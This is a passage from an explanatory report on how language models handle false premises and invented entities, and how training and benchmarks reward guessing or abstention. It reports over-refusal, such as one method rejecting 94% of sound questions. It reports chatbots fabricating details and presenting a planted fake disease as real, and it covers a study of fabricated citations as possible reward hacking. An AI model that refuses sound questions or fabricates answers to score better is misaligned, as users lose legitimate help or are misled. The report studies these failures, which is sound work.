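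On FalseQA, where half the questions have valid premises, 87.5% of the best method's mistakes were false alarms, in which it judged a valid premise to be false. Wang and Blanco suspect that some of the valid questions seem unnatural, such as one about the length of an arm. Later work found that false alarms were a much wider problem.

### Harm to ordinary questions

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested whether checking premises makes models worse at answering sound questions. They used four test sets that mix sound questions with false-premise ones: (QA)², CREPE, Syn-QA² and Cancer-Myth. Syn-QA² swaps facts in a database to produce questions such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The false-premise questions in Cancer-Myth build on common misconceptions about cancer.

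The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models. Gemini also graded each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the reply clearly and accurately corrected a faulty question or answered a sound one normally. A 1 on a sound question meant that the reply wrongly rejected its premise.

Across almost all settings, methods that did better on faulty questions did worse on sound ones. To estimate the overall effect in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They weighted the scores accordingly:

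overall score = 0.13 × score on faulty questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

The table applies this formula to the published grades for Gemini on Cancer-Myth, without any outside documents.

| Method | Faulty questions | Sound questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Answer with a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Answer with a prompt that says to look for errors first | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
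| Extract assumptions, check them, then answer | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Extract assumptions, write feedback on the question, then answer (PreWoMe) | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Ask whether the question has a false assumption, then answer or correct it | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

The method in the last row caught nearly all the false premises, but it also outright rejected 94% of the sound questions. It would usually have told someone who asked a sensible question about cancer treatment that their premise was wrong. With web search on, it rejected only 1% of the sound questions, but it handled faulty questions no better than answering directly.

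Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best overall. However, the tuned prompt matches it here and would score slightly higher if more questions were faulty (4.51 against 4.44 if 20% were, for example). The true share could easily be higher than 13%, because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the researchers expect more false premises in fields such as medicine and law. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the tuned prompt, which was optimized to raise the same judge's scores. The overall score also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but reinforcing a myth about cancer may do more damage than an unnecessary correction.

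The weak step was the fact check. When the researchers supplied correctly extracted assumptions, the models rejected nearly all the false ones but also most of the true ones:

| Checker | Cancer-Myth: false claims rejected | Cancer-Myth: true claims accepted | Syn-QA²: false claims rejected | Syn-QA²: true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, from memory | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
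| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages | 95% | 27% | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, from memory | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |

Turning on Gemini's reasoning mode made it accept even fewer true claims about cancer, 22% instead of 33% when it worked from memory.

The prompt probably contributed to this result. It allowed only "true" and "false", so a model that couldn't confirm a claim had no way to say so. Many of the rejections may have meant only "not confirmed", but the next step presented them to the user as corrections. A third verdict, "unresolved", would prevent this, although Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

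A checker is more likely to reject a sound question when it has to check several claims. Suppose the question makes three true assumptions and the checker accepts each with a probability of 0.76, Gemini's best figure in the table. If its errors are independent, it accepts all three only 44% of the time (0.76³).

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better checker will raise many false alarms if few questions are faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are right. In general, if p is the share of unanswerable questions, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sound questions that it flags:

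share of alarms that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The same detector looks much better on a test set with more unanswerable questions:

| Unanswerable questions per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 130 | 117 | 87 | 57% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Half the questions in (QA)² are faulty, as in the last row, so a detector tuned on such a set may produce a larger share of false alarms after release if faulty questions are rarer there. For 90% of its alarms to be right when only 5% of questions are faulty, it would have to flag about 0.5% of sound questions, rather than the 10% allowed when half are faulty.

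The detector may still be worth using, depending on how the system responds to an alarm. If it refuses to answer after every alarm, it wrongly refuses 95 questions to stop at most 45 fabrications. This is worthwhile only if a fabrication is more than about twice as harmful as a needless refusal.

It makes more sense for an alarm to trigger a second check. If a web search confirms 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 40 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, so roughly 80% are right. The system has then run searches on 140 questions instead of 1,000. This works only if the search doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes.

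*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports an experiment that supports checking premises selectively. A prompt to check premises made the model challenge both true and false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Using the prompt only on questions flagged by a probe of the model's hidden state tripled the share of challenges that were correct. The five models did poorly when asked directly whether a question's premise was sound. Four had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth did worse than chance.

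Asking a model to classify each question before answering can make its responses less accurate. Madiraju told one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to begin by labelling each question "answer", "ask" or "reject". Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested one prompt on one model, so other prompts may work better.

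### What search adds

A web search can supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training, but it helps much more with sound questions than with those that have a false premise. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and gave a fifth of them a false premise by changing a surname, date, country or quantity. The prompt told models that they could reply "I don't know" or "False premise question". The table gives the percentage of correct replies without documents and with five retrieved ones.

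| Model | Sound questions about a single fact | False-premise questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.3 → 82.5 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.1 → 80.6 | 10.0 → 1.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 → 81.0 | 8.0 → 35.0 |
| GPT-5 | 39.4 → 83.5 | 24.0 → 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9 → 78.5 | 39.5 → 22.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's high score without documents is misleading, because the model tended to label any question as having a false premise. Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 is more informative, since both used the documents well on questions with true premises, but only GPT-5 often used them to spot false premises.

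A retrieved page that almost matches the question can make a fabrication more likely. One of the questions is which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*. A page about the species may name a formation in another country, and a model that doesn't check the country will give that name as the answer. When the search found the right pages, GPT-4.1 mini detected only 6% of the false premises it had detected without documents, compared with 85% for GPT-5.

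Retrieving more documents does not reliably prevent wrong answers. When Do and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more documents, both models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on questions with flawed passages, including some that contradicted the question's premise. Models answered questions they should have refused and refused questions they could have answered. On tasks with several documents, even leading models gave the right reason for refusing less than half the time. Some models refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results. The search therefore needs a rule for comparing its results with each claim. For the bee paper, a page should count as a match only if the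 title, authors and year all agree, apart from differences small enough to be typing errors.

### Where search fails

Search works poorly for rare entities because a real village festival or minor novelist may have only one or two pages, which the search engine may not rank highly. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that an entity is fictitious. The same was true when researchers looked up invented names for their test sets.

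A search is more likely to miss a document written in a different language from the query. Do and colleagues measured how well search methods ranked the right documents among the first five results, on a scale from 0 to 100. For English questions, a standard keyword method scored 75.6 when the documents were in English and 13.4 when they were in other languages. An OpenAI method that compares meanings instead of words scored 69.4 and 50.2, respectively. All of these documents were in the collection being searched. A tester who looks for a Danish crystallographer should search in Danish too. For languages with few pages online, there may be no document to find.

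Some systems have no search, for example because they run offline or handle confidential records, so they can check a premise only against the model's memory. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a commercially deployed model that runs on the user's own device fabricated answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of 150 sound ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 questions had a false premise, the model would refuse about 15 of them and wrongly refuse about 7 of the other 950. Most of its refusals would be right, but it would fabricate answers to about 35 false-premise questions. Adding a strict premise check could make the model refuse too many sound questions instead, so developers would have to measure both rates again.

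### A disease planted on the web

Search can also return pages written to deceive. In early 2024, a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids in people who spend too long in front of screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer reviewed.

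By April 2024, chatbots were describing bixonimania, a fictitious disease, as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of the users' questions named bixonimania, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. These other questions had no false premise, and the chatbot introduced the disease itself.

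Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. When she described the symptoms, the disease came up only after she had ruled out more common causes, such as allergies and conjunctivitis. She had expected the blog posts to have little effect and a filter to keep out the preprints, and was surprised to be wrong about both.

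The papers on bixonimania contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text stated that the entire paper was made up. Reading the whole document could have revealed this, but a check that only searched for pages containing the name would have counted the papers as confirmation. Trusting only peer-reviewed sources would also have failed, because other researchers later cited the work and an article in a peer-reviewed journal described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

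The chatbots could have picked up information about the disease from training data or live search. Search is the likelier route for at least some of them, because only a few months passed between the first posts and the replies. Either way, asking the model for a confidence rating would have given little protection, because its training data or search results contained what looked like evidence.

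It is better to check where the evidence comes from. Two blog posts and two preprints from the same team count as one source, and a later paper that only cites them adds no evidence. For a real disease, a search should find patients, doctors or laboratories with no connection to the team that first described it. The preprint server has since removed both bixonimania preprints, and the disease has its own Wikipedia page. A search today should therefore support the reply that researchers invented the disease, which is a stronger answer than saying that the search found nothing.

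### "It does not exist" or "I could not find it"

In logic, the closed-world assumption is that anything missing from a database is false, as *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) explains. It is safe for a complete list, such as the winners of the Nobel Prize, but not for the web.

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let r be the probability, before searching, that the entity is real, and c the probability that the search would find it if it were. If an invented entity never produces a match, then:

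P(real | no match) = r × (1 − c) / (r × (1 − c) + 1 − r)

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before searching, that the thing a user asks about is real. If it is a paper that should appear in a journal's own list of contents, a search might have a 99% chance of finding it if it exists, so a failed search lowers the probability that it is real to 1%. For a private person with little presence online, the chance of finding them might be 30%, and a failed search lowers the probability only to 41%. The failed search justifies denying that the paper exists but not that the person does, even though both searches look the same to the user.

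The reply should claim no more than the search covered:

| Where the search found no match | What the reply can say |
|---|---|
| A journal's full contents for 2017 | The journal did not publish this paper in 2017 |
| A country's complete register of approved drugs | No approved drug in that country has this name |
| A large but incomplete index of papers | I could not find this paper |
| A web search for a private person | I could not find this person |
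| The model's memory alone | I don't recognise this name |

A general claim that something does not exist can be justified by its absence from a complete list of such things, or by positive evidence against it, such as an admission from the person who made it up. It can also be justified if the thing would have been widely recorded had it existed. For example, a model can deny that a war between France and Spain broke out in 1985 without checking a list of wars, because thousands of newspapers would have reported it.

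Henrike Valdsholm, the invented crystallographer, would have left far fewer traces if she had existed. If a web search finds nobody by that name, the right reply is "I could not find her". If her name were also missing from a complete register of Danish doctorates, a model could justifiably say that she didn't earn one in Denmark, but we can't tell from the question whether she studied there.

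## How training rewards guessing, and how it can reward declining

Searching for Valdsholm doesn't change the model itself, so without a search it will be just as likely to name her university the next time someone asks. This tendency comes from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant with example conversations and rewards for good replies.

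Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in base models, and that the most popular benchmarks then reward models for guessing. They expanded the argument in a 2026 *Nature* paper. The argument explains many wrong answers about real people, but applies only indirectly to invented people and false premises.

### Why a base model makes errors

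The first half of the argument compares producing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which does badly on the test must also produce errors:

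err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error.
- err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the total probability they have in the text.

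Suppose a model must state the birthdays of 100 people, and its training data includes none of them. There are 100 correct statements and 36,400 wrong ones, and nothing in the training data favors any of them. The model gives each a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so it labels them all invalid and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 100/36,400 − 0, or about 0.997. Guessing birthdays at random has an error rate of 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

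A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. The lower bound on errors allows for this through δ, the gap between the probability the model gives a group of statements and how often they appear in the training text. If "I don't know" appears 1% of the time, this model's δ is 0.99, which makes the bound too weak to require any errors. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model can improve its predictions by closing the gap. A base model therefore learns to write "I don't know" about as rarely as the people who wrote its training text.

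Post-training can break this pattern. Contrary to a common claim, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable for every language model, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have to be miscalibrated, as measured by δ. But miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, yet it still made mistakes.

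### Facts that appear only once

The best-known version of the bound concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training data has 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements that are the only mention of a fact, is then 20%.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how much the sample is missing. If 20% of a sample is things seen only once, the next draw has about a 20% chance of being something new. So about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model will answer them anyway, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong.

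Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, summarise this as a hallucination rate of at least 20%. The full theorem is slightly weaker. With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million examples, it falls to about 8%. When N is large, the bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

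The unavoidable errors in this example are about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. An ideal model could memorise a birthday that appears only once, in a single obituary. A high singleton rate is a sign that many other birthdays are missing.

### Invented names fall outside the theorem

The theorem counts errors on questions from the same source as the training data, and its birthday version assumes that each question has one correct answer. A question about Henrike Valdsholm probably fits neither. If error-free training text did include such a question, the reply could only abstain or say that she doesn't exist, and a calibrated model would learn to do the same. If the text never includes one, the question doesn't affect the error rate. In both cases, the theorem doesn't require a model to invent a university for her.

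A connection is still plausible, because a model can't easily distinguish an invented crystallographer from a real one whose biography was missing from its training data. If pretraining has taught it to guess about such real people, it will probably guess about Valdsholm too. Kalai and colleagues list questions unlike the training data, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, as a separate cause of errors, but they don't derive an error rate for such questions.

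The singleton rate is even less useful for predicting errors on false premises. The reason for Einstein's Nobel Prize appears in many sources, so the singleton rate for such facts is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for published papers, which models often get wrong by inventing references even though authors and databases mention the same paper many times. They suggest this may be because a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. Similarly, when a model accepts the false premise about Einstein, it more likely failed to use what it had learned than lacked the data.

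### Why guessing earns more than "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model scores best on average by always guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user conversations on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so bluffing can score higher than abstaining there too.

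They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that prompt therefore came from guessing less often rather than from having less knowledge.

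The proof that guessing always scores higher than abstaining also assumes that every question has a correct answer other than an abstention. A question about Valdsholm has no such answer. If the benchmark gives no points for abstaining on it, guessing and abstaining both score zero, and the model has no reason to prefer either. If the benchmark gives a point for abstaining, abstaining scores higher.

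What a model should do then depends on how many such questions the test contains. Let r be the probability that a question is sound, and g the probability that a guess is right if the question is sound. If abstaining earns a point only on unanswerable questions, guessing pays when:

r × g > 1 − r

A guess that a Danish crystallographer studied in Copenhagen might have a 60% chance of being right if the question is answerable (g = 0.6). Guessing then scores better on average than declining as long as fewer than 37.5% of similar-looking questions are unanswerable. If only 1% are unanswerable, even a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores better than declining. A benchmark with a few false premises among thousands of ordinary questions would therefore barely discourage guessing in a model that couldn't tell them apart. A model that could tell them apart would gain points by declining the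 false-premise questions, but too few to change its total much.

### Whether benchmarks are really to blame

The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how strongly benchmark scores influence what developers build. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise for these scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models under different grading rules. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says more cautiously that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but mostly encourage guessing.

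Pushback rates differ widely between developers' models, which is a reason to doubt that common benchmarks determine them. Arena reported that clear pushback on BullshitBench rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, and concluded that developers can train this behaviour. Anthropic achieved this increase while accuracy benchmarks remained popular. The incentive to guess can make pushback less common, but it doesn't prevent a developer from training it.

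In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of fabrication but don't separate the two empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions in law, science and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for obscure ones, and a third for works that don't exist. If models fabricate only because they can't recall a reference, they should treat obscure and non-existent works alike. If training rewards fabrication, they might treat them differently, because the honest reply is different for each.

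The main comparison used twelve open checkpoints (saved versions of a model at different stages of training) from three model families, each with a base model and three later stages. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted models would be most prone to fabricate. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect if it existed. Adding three checkpoints raised this to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

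When only the prompt changed, asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in the original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer didn't explain the difference. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The scorer rated the post-trained models' replies higher 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations.

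Rewarding replies that look well sourced would produce this pattern, but so would teaching a model to follow instructions, since a base model may not supply the citations it is asked for. Some of the fabrication rates are also too high, because the judge sometimes failed to find real works when its web search was working badly. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward causes the pattern would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

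Another possible objection to Kalai and colleagues is that better search would leave a model fewer questions to guess about. They reply that some questions will always lack an answer, and that accuracy scores still reward guessing whenever a search fails. This matters most for invented names, because a search for one should fail.

### Teaching a model to answer what it doesn't know

An older explanation is that the examples used in post-training can teach a model to guess. Suppose one example contains the question "When did doctors first identify Haverhill fever?" and the answer "1926". A model that learned the date in pretraining learns from this example to state facts it has already learned. If the date never appeared in its pretraining data, the model may instead learn to write a year after an unfamiliar name, including that of a fictitious disease such as Marwalk fever.

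In 2024, Katie Kang and colleagues found that models tend to answer unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar questions were answered in their fine-tuning examples. If the answer in those examples is "I don't know", the model learns to give that answer when it is unsure. The same year, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on new facts and found, according to Kalai and colleagues' summary, that hallucination could fall at first and then rise.

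Naboulsi's later experiment fits this account, since fabrication rose after post-training. But post-training also changed many other things, including how readily the models followed instructions. A direct test would use the same number and style of examples in every run and vary only whether the model could already state the facts in them.

This account explains fabrication about Marwalk fever better than it explains the error about Einstein. The name "Marwalk" is unfamiliar, like the names in the harmful examples. Everything in the question about Einstein is familiar, so a model trained to decline only unfamiliar questions could still answer "1921".

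### A score that makes abstention worthwhile

A penalty for wrong answers removes the reward for blind guessing. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can expect:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

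L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2, but the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) An equivalent rule gives t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

The table applies the rule to the two questions from the first section. The confidence of 0.06 in the answer about Valdsholm's university accounted for the possibility that she doesn't exist. For Einstein, 0.97 was the probability that "1921" would be right if the premise were true.

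| Threshold t | Penalty L | Valdsholm, confidence 0.06 | Einstein, ignoring the premise, 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.97 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.88 | +0.94 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.76 | +0.88 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −8.40 | +0.70 |

With any of these penalties, a model whose confidence reflects doubt that Valdsholm exists should abstain. But a model that ignores the premise about Einstein will still be confident enough to answer at the strictest threshold, because the penalties change the incentive to guess without correcting the confidence estimate. If a test has only sound questions, ignoring their premises never loses points, so the test wouldn't teach a model to check them.

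Penalties like this are an old idea in exams, and some AI developers already use them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes a net score that subtracts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then decide whether to guess based on the size of the penalty.

A test of the idea on SimpleQA used a safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When told that wrong guesses carried no penalty, the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

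| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers ordinary accuracy but improves scores when errors are penalized, which supports the claim that the usual scores discourage caution. But the models were far from perfect at following the rubric. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

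SimpleQA's questions have answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about fictitious entities. Like other consistency checks, comparing two answers also misses any fabrication that the model repeats. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model still needs a sensible default.

### Refusal examples chosen by testing the model

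Developers can also train a model on examples of when to decline. These examples are hard to choose, because training a model to refuse a question it can answer teaches it to withhold knowledge. For Llama 3, Meta tested the model before choosing the examples. Kazei describes a training stage that identifies questions the model answers confidently but wrongly, and generates refusals for them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

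This method needs questions with known answers, because developers have to establish that the model is wrong. Its effect on invented names therefore depends on whether the model generalizes beyond those questions. On *PhantomBench*, the 70B Llama model fabricated far more often than the 8B version, though refusal training may have helped both.

It is also unclear how many correct answers a model loses when it is trained on refusal examples. Llama 3.1 8B refused often in Robertson and colleagues' test and seems to have lost few correct answers as a result, but measuring the loss properly would require comparing the same model trained with and without those examples.

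### A special token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token to the vocabulary of several base models that stands for a lack of knowledge. They then continued pretraining on ordinary text, without collecting any questions or refusals. Whenever the model's favourite next token was wrong, the training target moved partly from the correct token to the new one. The share that moved was:

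λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the favourite token)

For example, suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.3 as the last word. The "I don't know" token's share of the target is ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.5), or 0.2, so training pushes the model towards 80% "France" and 20% "I don't know". The factor of ½ keeps the correct token's share at or above half. A separate penalty discourages the model from using "I don't know" when its most probable token was correct.

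The researchers reported precision (the share of answers that were right) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly). The table shows the percentages of all questions that Mistral 7B got right and wrong before and after training, calculated from these figures.

| Test | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 19.7 |
| PopQA | 35.5 → 20.5 | 64.5 → 5.7 |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 → 40.6 | 51.9 → 16.5 |
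| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 → 65.5 | 28.8 → 8.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 → 44.3 | 54.2 → 17.2 |

On TriviaQA, the model cut its errors by more than half with no loss of correct answers. On PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, it nearly stopped making errors but also lost about 42% of its correct answers. This was the largest loss on any of the tests, and PopQA's questions are the most like one about Haverhill fever, where a good method would keep as many correct answers as possible.

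Retraining had only a modest advantage over asking the original model several times and abstaining when no answer won a majority. On PopQA, repeated sampling answered 20.4% of questions correctly, almost the same share as the retrained model, and about 9% incorrectly, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Repeated sampling takes more computation for every question, while retraining happens only once. Retraining was also unsuitable for very small models, as the share of correct answers collapsed in those with 70 million and 160 million parameters.

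Cohen and colleagues didn't test the method on a set of invented entities. The new token should become more likely wherever the next word is hard to predict, so the model would probably produce it more often when asked for an invented novelist's birthday than when asked for her native language.

### Rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many replies, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward only distinguishes correct answers from everything else, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a fabrication. Several recent methods add a third reward level for abstaining.

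*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) turns the scoring rule into a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ plays the same role as L above. It suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 99%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and adjusts the reward a for abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than a, so the threshold for p is (1 + a)/2. A reward of 0 for abstaining gives a threshold of 50%, and a reward of 0.5 gives 75%.

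*TruthRL* (2025) shows how a three-level reward works in a common training method that compares several replies to the same question. Suppose three replies are wrong and one abstains. A two-level reward gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A three-level reward gives each wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, for an average of −0.75. The abstention is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below, so training makes abstention more likely. In groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, the model's abstention rate rose steadily during training.

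The same comparison can train a model to abstain too soon. Suppose it answers a question correctly in one attempt out of ten. A group of four attempts will contain no correct answer about 66% of the time. If the model also abstains occasionally, many groups will contain only errors and abstentions, and training will favour abstention before the model has had much chance to improve its answers. *KARL* (2026) calls this the abstention trap. It found that, early in training with a fixed three-level reward, such groups prevented accuracy from rising and could even lower it. Once every reply to a question is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model stops learning from that question.

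The model should learn always to abstain when asked about Valdsholm, a fictitious crystallographer. But training pushes it the same way on a hard question about a real crystallographer, because neither group of replies contains a correct answer. To learn the difference, the model needs enough correct attempts at hard questions and some internal signal that distinguishes them from questions about fictitious people. Without that signal, training can only raise or lower its willingness to answer both kinds of question.

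### Rewards that could discourage pushback

Most of these rewards assume that each question has a correct answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a reply escapes the penalty only if it matches that answer or says "I don't know". This reward could punish the best reply if it were applied unchanged to questions with false premises. If the answer key for the question about Einstein's prize lists "1921", the reply "he didn't win it for relativity" counts as wrong. It would also count as wrong if the key accepted only "I don't know".

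*Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs* (2025) includes unanswerable questions in training. Its method rewards a fixed abstention sentence for these questions and penalises invented answers. A fixed sentence doesn't identify which premise is false, so the method suits questions about invented entities, such as Valdsholm, better than questions with false premises about real people, such as Einstein.

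A simple change would be to reward a justified correction as much as a correct answer, and penalize an unjustified one as much as a wrong answer. The penalty matters because models told to look for false premises often reject true ones, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found. The training set would need the same kinds of control question as a test set, or the model could get the reward by objecting to every unfamiliar name.

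Another approach rewards honest confidence instead of abstention. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model should give an answer and a confidence q, and receive:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the model earns most by reporting q = p. A fabricated university for Valdsholm would get −0.81 with 90% confidence, and 0 with 0% confidence.

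This rewards the model for lowering its confidence, but not for leaving out the fabrication. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about measuring calibration, since a model could invent every answer, report 0% confidence in all of them and have no calibration error. An application could hide answers below a confidence threshold, but this would filter out fabrications only if training had taught the model to lower q when the premise might be false. Training on sound questions alone wouldn't teach that, for the same reason as with the scoring rule.

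Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *I-CALM* (2026) uses instructions to encourage abstention and leaves the model's weights fixed. This approach takes less effort to try than retraining and is easy to reverse, but it relies on the model to follow the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues found that models followed stated confidence thresholds only loosely.

The remedies differ in what their tests can say about unanswerable questions:

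| Remedy | Invented entities or false premises | Cost on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's refusal examples | Not the target of training; *PhantomBench* later tested Llama models | No comparison with and without the examples |
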